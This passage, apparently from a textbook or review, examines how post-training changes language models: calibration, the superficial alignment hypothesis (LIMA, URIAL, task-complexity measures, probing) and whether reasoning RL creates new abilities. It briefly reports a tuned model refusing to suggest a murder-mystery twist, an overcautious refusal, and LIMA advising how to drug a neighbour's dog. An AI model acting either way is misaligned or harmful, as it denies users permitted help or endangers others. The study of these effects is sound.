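People who read a chatbot's replies need its words to be calibrated, because a phrase such as "90% sure" or "likely" is all they have to judge its confidence by. The evidence on this kind of calibration is mixed, and a low expected calibration error (ECE) on a multiple-choice test does little to establish it.

A company that can check only some of a model's answers mainly needs the wrong ones to have lower confidence, and the exact percentages don't matter. In *The Alignment Tax*, Qwen3-14B got 84.4% of 500 GSM8K problems right. Setting aside the half of its answers with the highest token entropy raised accuracy on the rest to 93.2%. Answer length isn't a calibrated probability, but setting aside the longest half instead raised accuracy to 96.0%, because the model's wrong answers tended to be longer.

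Exact percentages matter when someone has to weigh costs. If a check costs £5 and an uncaught error costs £100, it pays to check any answer with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. A model that reports 97% confidence but is right only 80% of the time would lead its user to skip checks worth making. A temperature fitted on questions with known answers can correct this, but the correction may not carry over to other questions. When Tan and colleagues fitted a temperature on one set of factual questions and used it on a second, the ECE was about 9 points worse on average than with a temperature fitted on the second set. Their linear map, which is trained using the base model rather than correct answers, did about as well on new datasets as on the one it was trained on.

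## LIMA and URIAL: how small a change makes an assistant

If a simple calculation can recover much of a base model's confidence from its tuned version, tuning may leave most of what the model knows in place. The superficial alignment hypothesis makes the broader claim that a language model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that tuning mainly teaches it a format for talking to users. Two experiments from 2023 made the idea popular. LIMA turned a base model into an assistant with 1,000 training examples, and URIAL did it with a prompt and no training. Later work also found that the change can be small by several measures, but that small changes can make a model much better or worse at reasoning and judgement.

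### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the hypothesis that tuning only teaches a model which "subdistribution of formats" to use, and predicted that a small set of good examples would therefore be enough. They fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts paired with answers, using the ordinary supervised loss and no preference training. Of these pairs, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, 50 came from an existing collection of language tasks, and the team wrote the other 200. The prompts varied widely, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant.

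Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other assistants on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against OpenAI's RLHF-trained text-davinci-003. LIMA also did better than the same base model fine-tuned on the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset.

These percentages count ties in LIMA's favour, so people preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time and Claude's 54% of the time. Only the Alpaca model shared LIMA's base model, so the other comparisons mix the effects of pretraining and tuning. The results show that a thousand examples can produce a decent assistant, but not that further tuning adds nothing.

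Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of data more directly on a 7B model. They increased the number of Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold, and the quality of the answers, as graded by ChatGPT, stayed flat. Filtering the examples for quality and style, with the number held at 2,000, raised the grade by half a point on a six-point scale.

LIMA's training set contained no conversations with more than one exchange, and in six of ten test conversations the model stopped following instructions within three turns. The team added 30 example dialogues and trained again from the base model. Failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to one in 46. Thirty dialogues seem too few to teach a model how conversation works, so this is probably the paper's best evidence that tuning brings out abilities the base model already had.

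LIMA was weaker on safety. Its training set had 13 examples of how to handle harmful requests, and it responded safely to six of ten test prompts with malicious intent. When a user planned to slip something into the food of a neighbour's dog, LIMA recommended a drug and explained how to give it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LIMA is less robust than commercial products.

### Comparing two models token by token

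LIMA's evidence is indirect, since it shows only that little data is needed. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked at what tuning changes in the text itself. They had a tuned model answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most likely token. For every token in those answers, they gave the base model the prompt and the preceding part of the answer, then checked how highly it ranked that token.

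| Base model's rank for the tuned model's token | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| First (unchanged) | 77.7% |
| Second or third (slightly changed) | 14.5% |
| Fourth or lower (strongly changed) | 7.8% |

These figures are for Llama 2 7B and its chat version. In two other 7B pairs, the tuned model had received only supervised fine-tuning, and the share of strongly changed tokens was similarly small.

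Most of the strongly changed tokens concerned style or safety, such as "Thank", "However", "Here", "Remember", "sorry" and "cannot". In an answer about the Chihuahua, most of the tokens giving the breed's name, weight and length were also the base model's first choice. The changes were largest at the start of an answer. After about five tokens, the tuned model's choice was on average among the base model's top five, and towards the end the base model often gave it a probability close to 1.

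This is good evidence that the base model can supply the facts once an answer has started. It is weaker evidence that the two models behave alike, because the base model predicts each token from text that the tuned model wrote rather than from its own.

Comparing ranks also misses changes in probability. If tuning raises the probability of the base model's most likely token from 40% to 99%, the method counts that token as unchanged. A model could therefore lose most of its variety without any token changing rank.

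*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures how widely a model spreads probability across tokens, which token ranks don't show. Its branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between at each step. Tuning typically cut it by a factor of two to five, and at the start of an answer it sometimes fell from 12 to 1.2. Tuning can therefore change the distribution a great deal while the most likely tokens stay the same. But a base model's branching factor also dropped quickly when its answer began with a short opening in the style of a tuned model. Base models seem to be able to produce the narrow range of continuations typical of tuned models already, but they usually don't begin an answer in a way that leads to them.

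### An assistant made with a prompt

If the opening and style of a response matter most, a suitable prompt might replace tuning. Lin and Ravichander's team wrote one and called the method URIAL. The 1,011-token prompt contains a general description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then three example questions with answers. The answers restate the question in a friendly way, give a numbered list and end with a short summary. One question is about how to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer expresses sympathy, explains the ethical problem and suggests something constructive.

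The team tested the method on 800 ordinary requests and 200 harmful ones. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, three of which appear below with the average of all six.

| | Helpful | Factual | Safe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base with a simple template | 3.05 | 3.14 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Llama 2 7B, base with URIAL | 4.22 | 4.16 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Llama 2 7B, tuned | 4.10 | 4.26 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
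| Mistral 7B, base with URIAL | 4.57 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 4.63 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 4.36 | 4.29 | 4.75 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B, base with URIAL | 4.72 | 4.65 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
| Llama 2 70B, tuned | 4.50 | 4.54 | 5.00 | 4.67 |

With the prompt, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B scored higher on average than the officially tuned versions, but the base version of Llama 2 7B did not. The style of the examples seems to have mattered a lot, since Llama 2 7B averaged only 3.18 with plainly written examples and no general description. This fits the hypothesis, but it also suggests that the graders reward the friendly, well-organised style that the prompt demonstrates.

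Tuning sometimes made answers worse. When asked whether Facebook had changed its company name, the tuned Mistral answered no, while the base model with URIAL gave the correct new name. The tuned Llama 2 70B refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery. But Lin, Ravichander and colleagues found that open models, with or without URIAL, were weak at code and mathematics compared with OpenAI's models, and they say such tasks may still need tuning.

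*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) retested URIAL with more base models on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, and found less favourable results. The prompted base models were competitive on the first turn but fell short of their official tuned versions, except for Llama 2 70B and the first Mistral 7B, both in the original experiment. They did much worse on the second turn, probably because URIAL's examples contain no follow-up questions. Zhou and colleagues filled the same gap with 30 dialogues.

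### Style levels off before reasoning does

Both experiments relied mainly on graders' opinions of chat answers. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tasks with correct answers instead. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of arithmetic, coding, instruction following or questions that need several facts. Scores followed a power law,

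P ∝ D^(1/b)

where P is the score, D is the number of examples and b is a constant for each model and task. Each doubling of the data multiplied the score by about the same factor, and within the range they tested there was no early plateau of the kind that LIMA's quantity test had found.

GPT-4o sorted the wrong answers by type, which showed what was improving. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, Llama 3 8B had already stopped making most of its formatting errors, as the hypothesis predicts. Its reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the number of examples grew.

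They also trained Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 arithmetic examples from GSM8K. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems and the arithmetic version 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to these problems using LIMA's grading instructions, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the arithmetic version less than 1% of the time. A preference test can therefore favour the less accurate model, so LIMA's preference results against GPT-4 and Claude are weak evidence of its ability.

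However, the scores do not prove that tuning created new ability. Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have improved their reasoning or just learned to apply reasoning they already had. Their case against the claim about knowledge is more straightforward, because fine-tuning can teach a model about events after its pretraining data ended. They report that a model already tuned on multi-step questions learned and used such facts better than a base model.

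Much of the argument depends on what counts as a format. Writing out the steps of a calculation is a way of presenting an answer, but many models also rely on it to get the answer right. If it counts as format, then teaching a format can greatly improve arithmetic, and "superficial" is a misleading word for it. It could instead count as an ability, but then a few examples can supply an ability that a base model seems to lack, since the model rarely writes out the steps unprompted.

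Lambert, whose textbook supplied several earlier examples, calls the hypothesis wrong in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay for the newsletter Interconnects. Lambert argues that post-training now goes beyond style and shapes behaviour such as long chains of thought. But Lambert also thinks post-training draws out what the base model can already do. The essay therefore disputes the idea that tuning teaches only style, but not the importance of pretraining.

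### A few tokens can redirect an answer

At URIAL's rate of 7.8%, a 200-token answer has about 16 strongly changed tokens, and each affects everything after it. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, tested how much such tokens matter. The team compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

The base model wrote solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Wherever its next-token probabilities differed from a trained model's by more than a set amount, the trained model chose the token, and then the base model continued. With one of the trained models, about 38 substitutions per solution, less than 4% of the tokens, raised accuracy from 8% to 25%, matching the trained model. In the reverse experiment, putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into each of the trained model's solutions lowered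 accuracy to 8%. Most of those tokens looked reasonable to a reader.

With a more heavily trained version, it took more substitutions, about 280 tokens or 7.8% of the text, to raise the base model's accuracy from 8% to 44%. In both cases accuracy rose gradually with the number of substitutions, and even the first few made a measurable difference.

So a low share of changed tokens is poor evidence that a change is superficial. The experiment also gives the hypothesis some support, because the base model wrote more than nine tenths of the successful solutions. Even where the two models' predictions differed strongly, the trained model's most probable token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time. But the base model's output alone did not show where it needed correction, so the procedure had to consult the trained model at every position. These results concern reinforcement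 learning, which may or may not create new reasoning ability; supervised tuning of the same base model changed far more of the token probabilities.

### How short a program is enough

In February 2026, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to replace the vague terms with a quantity. They ask how much information someone must add to a model to reach a given score on a task:

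C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that, with access to the model θ, scores at least δ on task T

In this version, the hypothesis is that many tasks would take a very long program to solve from scratch but only a short one with access to a pretrained model. It no longer uses the terms "knowledge" and "format".

A program here is a Python script together with any data it needs. The model's weights and the standard software libraries don't count toward its length. The script might contain a prompt, a set of examples on which to fine-tune the model, or a small set of extra parameters called an adapter. LIMA and URIAL are both ways to write a short program, so they can be compared by length. The team compressed prompts and examples using the model itself, because text that the model predicts well takes few bits to store. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest possible program,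 so every measurement is an upper limit on it.

The team tested SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B on school arithmetic (GSM8K), English-to-French translation, and IFEval, a test of precise instructions that a program can check. They mostly used checkpoints from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before the developers switched to more carefully selected data. Without adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the arithmetic problems. A 545-byte program raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%, and a 499-byte program raised Olmo 3 7B's translation score from 22.6 to 34.4. Half a kilobyte cannot contain much arithmetic or French, so this is strong evidence that the pretrained models already had most of what they needed.

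The best scores required larger programs. On IFEval, every model needed more than a megabyte to reach its maximum. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with 151 kilobytes, and larger programs barely improved on that. The team concludes that saturating the task may take considerably more information. This also answers Raghavendra and colleagues, whose rising scores are compatible with the new definition because a small program can reach a good score even if an excellent score requires a far larger one.

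Another experiment compared SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B at three points: with random weights, after pretraining and after post-training. With random weights, no program got Olmo 3 7B above 1.1% on GSM8K. After pretraining, the best score was 67.6%, but reaching it took a program of about 600 kilobytes. After post-training, making the program longer than about one kilobyte made hardly any difference. The team concluded that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach.

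That summary fits Olmo 3 7B better than SmolLM3. The pretrained SmolLM3's arithmetic score kept rising until the program reached about 6 gigabytes, which is long enough to replace the whole model, since its three billion parameters take up roughly that much space at 16 bits each. Post-training also raised the best score from 58.4% to 82.8%, so it did more than shorten the program needed to reach a score that was already available. Both developers had included training data for GSM8K and IFEval in post-training, which could explain part of the effect, and the team ran two further tasks to check for this.

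In their definition, Vergara-Browne and colleagues deliberately don't specify how short a "short" program must be or how high a "strong" score must be. They also count only the length of the finished program, so a 500-byte prompt counts as short even if it took a long search to find. Program length measures how much information tuning adds but not how much that information changes the model's behavior, since one bit is enough to switch a model between two quite different ways of behaving.

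### What a model represents and what it answers

In *Represented but misread* (November 2026), Laubrock looked inside language models to find out whether post-training changes the information a model holds about a text or the way it turns that information into an answer. He compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, including Gemma 3, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, with their post-trained versions.

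The main task was to judge whether a German text was by a person or an AI. The texts were chat messages, newspaper passages and textbook summaries. To measure what a model represents, Laubrock trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read the correct answer from the model's internal activations. To measure what it answers, Laubrock compared the probabilities of the words for "AI" and "human" as the next token. Both results use a sensitivity score,

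d′ = √2 · z(AUROC)

where z converts a probability to a position on the normal curve. A score of 0 is chance, 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, and a negative score means that the model leans towards "AI" more for human texts than for AI texts.

The probes did well, with median scores of 1.35 on the chat messages, 2.66 on the newspaper passages and 3.70 on the summaries. The models' answers were mostly close to chance and often below it. Post-training made them worse in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average. The drop varied a good deal with the model, the kind of text and the wording of the prompt. In the models with released checkpoints, most of it came with supervised tuning. (Classifiers that only counted words did about as well as the probes, so the clues were ordinary features of style that the answers failed to use.)

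Negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", gave the opposite result. The probes separated true from false ones perfectly in every base model, but the answers of the Apertus 1.5 8B base model scored −0.88 and those of OLMo 2 7B scored 0.80. Supervised tuning raised Apertus to 4.54, the maximum possible on this test, and OLMo 2 to 3.36. The answers of the Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models were already perfect.

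To find where tuning had changed the model, Laubrock copied internal states from one version into the other while both processed the same prompt. From about the middle of the network onwards, copying the states for the text itself made little or no difference. Copying the states for the words after it, where the prompt asks for an answer, transferred most or all of the effect of tuning. The pattern was less clear in the lower layers. In OLMo 2, copying the states for the negated statement alone transferred 82% of the improvement at layer 12 of 32, so tuning had changed how the model represents a negated sentence as well as how it answers questions about one.

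Laubrock considers this partial support for the hypothesis. Most of the information was there before tuning, and probes trained on a base model's representation of a text usually worked on the tuned model too. But the change went well beyond format. It involved early and middle layers, and the quality of the model's judgements depended on it.

Laubrock showed that little data is needed to do this by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 news articles, each labelled correctly as human or AI writing. Sensitivity rose to 2.18 on the newspaper passages and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, compared with about zero for both when the labels were random. It fell to −0.58 on the chat messages, because the features that mark AI writing in news tended to mark human writing in chats. The probes still worked as well on the chats as before.

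Two thousand examples changed which information the model used, for better or worse depending on the text. That result does not explain why the official tuning made authorship judgements worse. OLMo 2's supervised tuning data included more than 2,600 requests to judge whether a statement was true and apparently none to judge who wrote a text, which fits the pattern. But training on only the 20,000 conversations, about 2% of that data, did not reproduce the decline. The models were small by 2026 standards, and many gave the same one-word answer to nearly every text, so the scores mostly reflect slight differences in probability that a user would never see.

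## Reasoning training compared with repeated sampling from the base model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes models much better at mathematics and programming. The superficial alignment hypothesis raises the question of whether the trained model can solve problems that its base model could not, or only solves more reliably the problems that the base model already solved occasionally. Researchers can test this by letting the base model try each problem hundreds of times. In 2025 this test seemed to show that training makes models more reliable but gives them no new abilities. Later experiments have found exceptions, including some where training rewards partial success or lets a model act over many steps.

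### Pass@k

Running exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate of pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once, so researchers usually generate a larger number, n, count the correct ones, c, and compute

pass@k = average over problems of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. If two of ten attempts are correct, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. Treating 2/10 as the true success rate would give 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67, and estimates of that kind are too low on average.

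A trained model can solve more problems than its base model when each gets one attempt per problem, but fewer when k, the number of attempts, is large. Suppose the trained model always solves 60 of 100 problems and never solves the other 40, while the base model has a 5% chance per attempt on 90 of the problems and no chance on the other 10.

| Attempts per problem | Trained model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
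| 1 | 60% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 60% | 36% |
| 22 | 60% | 61% |
| 100 | 60% | 89% |

The trained model gains nothing from extra attempts, because on a given problem it either always succeeds or always fails. The base model overtakes it at the 22nd attempt.

### The curves cross

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They compared each of four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B) with a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The six benchmarks ranged from school arithmetic to AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition. Both versions got the same prompt, with no worked examples, which probably handicapped the base models.

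With one attempt per problem (k = 1), the trained models were well ahead. The base models caught up when k reached the tens or hundreds, then pulled ahead. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Tests on code and on problems with pictures gave similar curves, but they are weaker evidence about base models because their starting models had already been tuned in other ways.

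Longer training raised the model's score at k = 1 but lowered it further below the base model's at k = 256. On unseen competition problems, the Qwen2.5 7B base model scored 10.2% at k = 1 and 69.1% at k = 256. The trained model scored 25.1% and 68.3% after 150 steps, and 28.3% and 63.9% after 450 steps. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's recovered only part of the loss. Adding a small KL penalty, which should preserve variety, left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, produced higher scores than the base model's at every k.

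Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets an upper bound on what this kind of training achieves, but one of the six reinforcement learning algorithms they compared, Reinforce++, scored about half a point above the base model at k = 256 on all three sets of problems. Short training runs seem to have left the range of problems the model could solve roughly unchanged, while long runs seem to have narrowed it.

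They also found that the base model was as likely to write the trained model's solutions as the more probable of its own solutions. They measured this on only two problems. The measurement also averages over all the tokens in a solution, so a few decisive tokens that the base model would rarely choose could hardly affect the result.

### Lucky guesses

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed uniformly at random 1,024 times per problem would answer about 64% of the problems correctly at least once. Language models don't guess uniformly, but a high score at large k could still be partly due to luck.

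Yue's team checked by hand whether correct answers came from sound reasoning. They read every solution with a correct answer to the hardest problems, which a model got right in fewer than 5% of attempts. On school arithmetic, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME, they first removed problems that a model could sometimes answer without any working, which left 18. The base model had sound reasoning for five of the six hardest problems it solved, and the trained model for four of six. The base model's count excludes a seventh problem that the team considered unclear.

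Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, applied a similar standard to every solution. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, uses the same formula as pass@k but counts an attempt as correct only if both its reasoning and its answer are right. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as before, but on CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 problems are the better test because they came out after the base model's training data ended. The difference was small on easier benchmarks, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

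An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning in each solution several times. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand, but a model of that size makes mistakes. The judge also had to reject incomplete reasoning, which could lower the score of a base model that skips steps.

In their explanation, training improves reasoning even though the checker grades only the answer. Sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does, so it earns more reward on average, and training makes it more likely. The argument fails on problems where a shortcut works just as well. In their own training run, the model learned to answer most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, yet many of those correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) also concludes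 that rewarding answers alone is not enough to make the written reasoning checkable or to make the answer depend on it.

The format of the answer may matter as much as the training. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) gave a model 192 attempts at each of 50 hard problems and counted only solutions with sound reasoning. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 5 problems when it answered directly and 25 when told to think at length first. Training in the direct format raised the direct-answer score from 5 to 26, so changing the format alone achieved most of that gain. The trained model solved 30 when it thought at length.

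### Problems that only the trained model solves

There is a straightforward reason to expect ordinary reinforcement learning to stay within the base model's range. GRPO, the most common algorithm, samples a group of answers to each problem and gives each one a score,

(r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If every answer to a problem is wrong, all the rewards are zero, so no answer scores above the average and the model learns nothing from it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need a new approach therefore provide no signal.

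Partial credit can help a model learn tasks that it never solves at first. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tested this with a tuned 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and a family of programming tasks that the model had not solved in any of its attempts. Rewarding only complete solutions failed. When the reward was instead the share of test cases that a program passed, the model still solved under 1% of the tasks for about 450 steps, then suddenly learned the key strategy and eventually solved nearly all of them.

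Longer training may be another. In ProRL (2025), the best-known reply to Yue's team, Liu, Diao and colleagues tested prolonged reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues report that the ProRL team found new patterns of reasoning but also some loss in pass@k, and suspected that earlier runs had covered a single subject and stopped before real exploration began. *AuXSpec* (2026) cites ProRL as finding that long training helps most where the starting model is weak.

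*AuXSpec* reports one of the clearest results on a larger model. Its 27-billion-parameter model learned to write executable specifications, which are conditions that a program's output must satisfy. After supervised tuning, it solved 85.7% of the test problems within 256 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 88.2% within eight attempts and eventually 96.3%. The reinforcement-trained version solved 33 problems that the supervised version did not, and missed one that the supervised version solved. The comparison starts from a supervised model rather than the base model, so a loss of variety during supervised tuning could account for part of the gap.

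The choice of training objective also matters. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained with the MaxRL method solved every AIME 2025 problem that the base model or a GRPO-trained model solved, plus three that neither did. The base model and the GRPO-trained model both assigned very low probability to the MaxRL model's 15 correct solutions to those three problems. Yue's team found the opposite for their two problems.

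Yue and colleagues had suggested that training might extend what models can solve if they could act, see what happened and try again. Results on agents, models that work through a task in many steps, support this so far. On one category of tasks in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), the untrained agent was slightly ahead at k = 1 (36.3% against 33.5%), the curves crossed near k = 4, and the trained agent led by 4 points at k = 64. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also found trained agents ahead as k grew, in tests of several algorithms on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

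The result may also depend on whether reinforcement learning starts from the pretrained model. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretraining checkpoint, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on school arithmetic. When supervised tuning came first, reinforcement learning only made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

Other recent work still finds the 2025 pattern. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) reports that training rarely made the model able to solve the kinds of physics problem that the base model had failed in all 64 attempts. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), which tested recall of facts, the trained models' lead shrank as k approached 256, which suggests that the base models already contained the facts but rarely retrieved them. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls the crossing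 of the curves "the whole story", based on a 14B model whose pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, or from 20 to 19 of the 30 test problems.

### At a trillion parameters

Few of these experiments used models close in size to today's leading ones. The main exception is *Ring-Zero*, in which Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained two base models, with 104 billion and one trillion parameters, by reinforcement learning with no supervised tuning first. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They call these phases "discovery" and "sharpening", and suggest that both sides of the argument had described part of the same process. A short run, or one that starts from a model already past the first phase, would show only sharpening.

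After the first stage of training, the larger model solved 84.2% of AIME 2026 problems on the first attempt and the smaller one solved 65.3%. Tang and colleagues then used the trained trillion-parameter model to generate solutions, kept the shortest correct ones, trimmed them, and used them for supervised fine-tuning of the original base model. The fine-tuned model scored 88.1%, higher than the model that generated the solutions.

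Competition mathematics may soon be of little use in this debate. Six of the eight other models in their comparison scored above 95% on AIME 2026 in a single attempt, which leaves almost no problems that more attempts could help solve.

### Better answers from the base model by sampling alone

If training mostly makes likely solutions more likely, a sampling method should be able to do the same without training. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) sample complete solutions in proportion to p^α, where p is the base model's probability for the whole solution and α is above 1, usually 4 in their experiments.

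This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the probabilities one token at a time. Suppose a model can start with method A, which leads to one solution with a probability of 0.4, or method B, which leads to three solutions with a probability of 0.2 each. A temperature of 0.5 squares the first-step probabilities, 0.4 and 0.6, so the model chooses B 69% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of complete solutions instead gives 0.16 for A and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for B, so the model chooses A 57% of the time. Karan and Du argue that sharpening the probabilities of complete solutions helps with reasoning because it avoids first steps that look promising but lead only to unlikely solutions.

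Nobody can list every possible solution, so their program works by revision. It writes 192 tokens, picks a random point in the text so far and rewrites everything after it. It then replaces the old version, y, with the new one, y′, with probability

min( 1, [ p(y′)^α · g(y | y′) ] / [ p(y)^α · g(y′ | y) ] )

where g(y′ | y) is the probability of proposing y′ as a revision of y. After ten proposed revisions it moves on to the next 192 tokens. It needs no answer key, only the base model's own probabilities. The table gives the percentage of questions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered correctly with one final answer each.

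| | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| After reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling came close to the trained model on mathematics and beat it on programming, which the training had not covered. On MATH-500 it matched the base model's pass@k at large k, so it gained accuracy without losing variety. But a low temperature alone produced most of the improvement, and power sampling generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) trace much of the waste to revisions at points where the next token is nearly certain. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy from a version that runs 7 to 40 times faster.

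The method helps much less on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested it on three base models in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026). On MATH-500 it added 2 to 4 points, but reinforcement learning was still roughly 9 to 11 points better. On AIME it was no better overall than always taking the most likely token, and with Qwen3-8B it was worse. More solutions got stuck in repetition or ended without an answer. Sharpening the base model's probabilities therefore seems to explain a good part of the gain on moderately difficult problems but little of it on hard ones.

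Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise the Qwen3-4B base model's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained model nearly always opened with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with that word raised its score to 13.2%, about a third of the gain. They then also substituted the trained model's tokens where the two models disagreed, much as in *Sparse but Critical*. This changed about 4% of the text and raised the score to 18.4%. The mixture solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Most of the accuracy gain is evidently possible without losing variety, though the mixture requires running both models at every step.

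### Being right the first time

A high pass@256 is useful only to someone who can recognise the correct answer among 256. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* notes that comparisons at large k assume a perfect checker. Programmers with thorough unit tests have something close to one, as do mathematicians who write proofs in a language that a computer can verify, but a person with a tax question does not. Taking the most common answer doesn't help when a model is right 5% of the time and gives some wrong answer more often. For most users, going from 10% to 28% at the first attempt matters far more than losing a few points at k = 256. This does not contradict Yue and colleagues, who use pass@k to measure a model's limits, not its usefulness.

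Coverage matters more to developers, because a model that has lost its rare solutions is a worse starting point for the next round of reinforcement learning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found that checkpoints with a higher pass@k generally did better after reinforcement learning, which makes sense if the training needs occasional successes to learn from.

### Eliciting a capability and creating one

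In May 2026, Li and Liu proposed separating two claims that researchers tend to conflate, that training elicits a capability and that it creates one. Training elicits a capability if it makes the model more reliable at something it could already do in practice, and creates one if it lets the model do something it previously could not do in practice. The qualifier "in practice" is needed because a language model gives nearly every string of tokens some probability, so on a strict reading no training could ever create a capability. Li and Liu therefore define a model's *accessible support* as the behaviours it can produce within a finite budget for sampling, search and training.

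The best evidence that training elicited an existing ability is that the base model already succeeds when it gets many attempts. Li and Liu add a useful control, which is to fine-tune the base model on its own rare successes and see whether it improves as much as it does with reinforcement learning. Evidence that training created a new ability has to show that the base model fails even with many attempts, and explain what changed. Search can preserve a promising partial solution, a tool can supply information the model lacks, and a reward for intermediate steps can guide it through a sequence it would almost never complete by chance. The programming tasks in *RL Grokking Recipe* fit this description well, since the model learned them with partial credit and failed without it.

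On this view, the name of a training method is not enough to determine what the training adds to the base model. Tang's trillion-parameter base model reached 88.1% through supervised tuning, but it was tuned on solutions that only reinforcement learning had made available in large numbers.

The definition is weak because the answer depends on how many attempts the base model gets. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, training that makes it reliable counts as eliciting a capability if the test allows 100,000 attempts, but as creating one if the test allows 100. Zero successes also don't show that a problem is beyond the model. After 256 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.2% at 95% confidence, so some of *AuXSpec*'s 33 newly solved problems may have been within the earlier model's reach. A single prompt is also a poor test of what a model can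 do, because one opening word can recover a third of a training gain and a change of format can raise the number of solved problems from 5 to 25. Anyone who claims that training created a capability should first test the base model with worked examples, the trained model's format and a good sampling method, and report how many attempts it had.

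## Olmo 3: the training stages at which answers become alike

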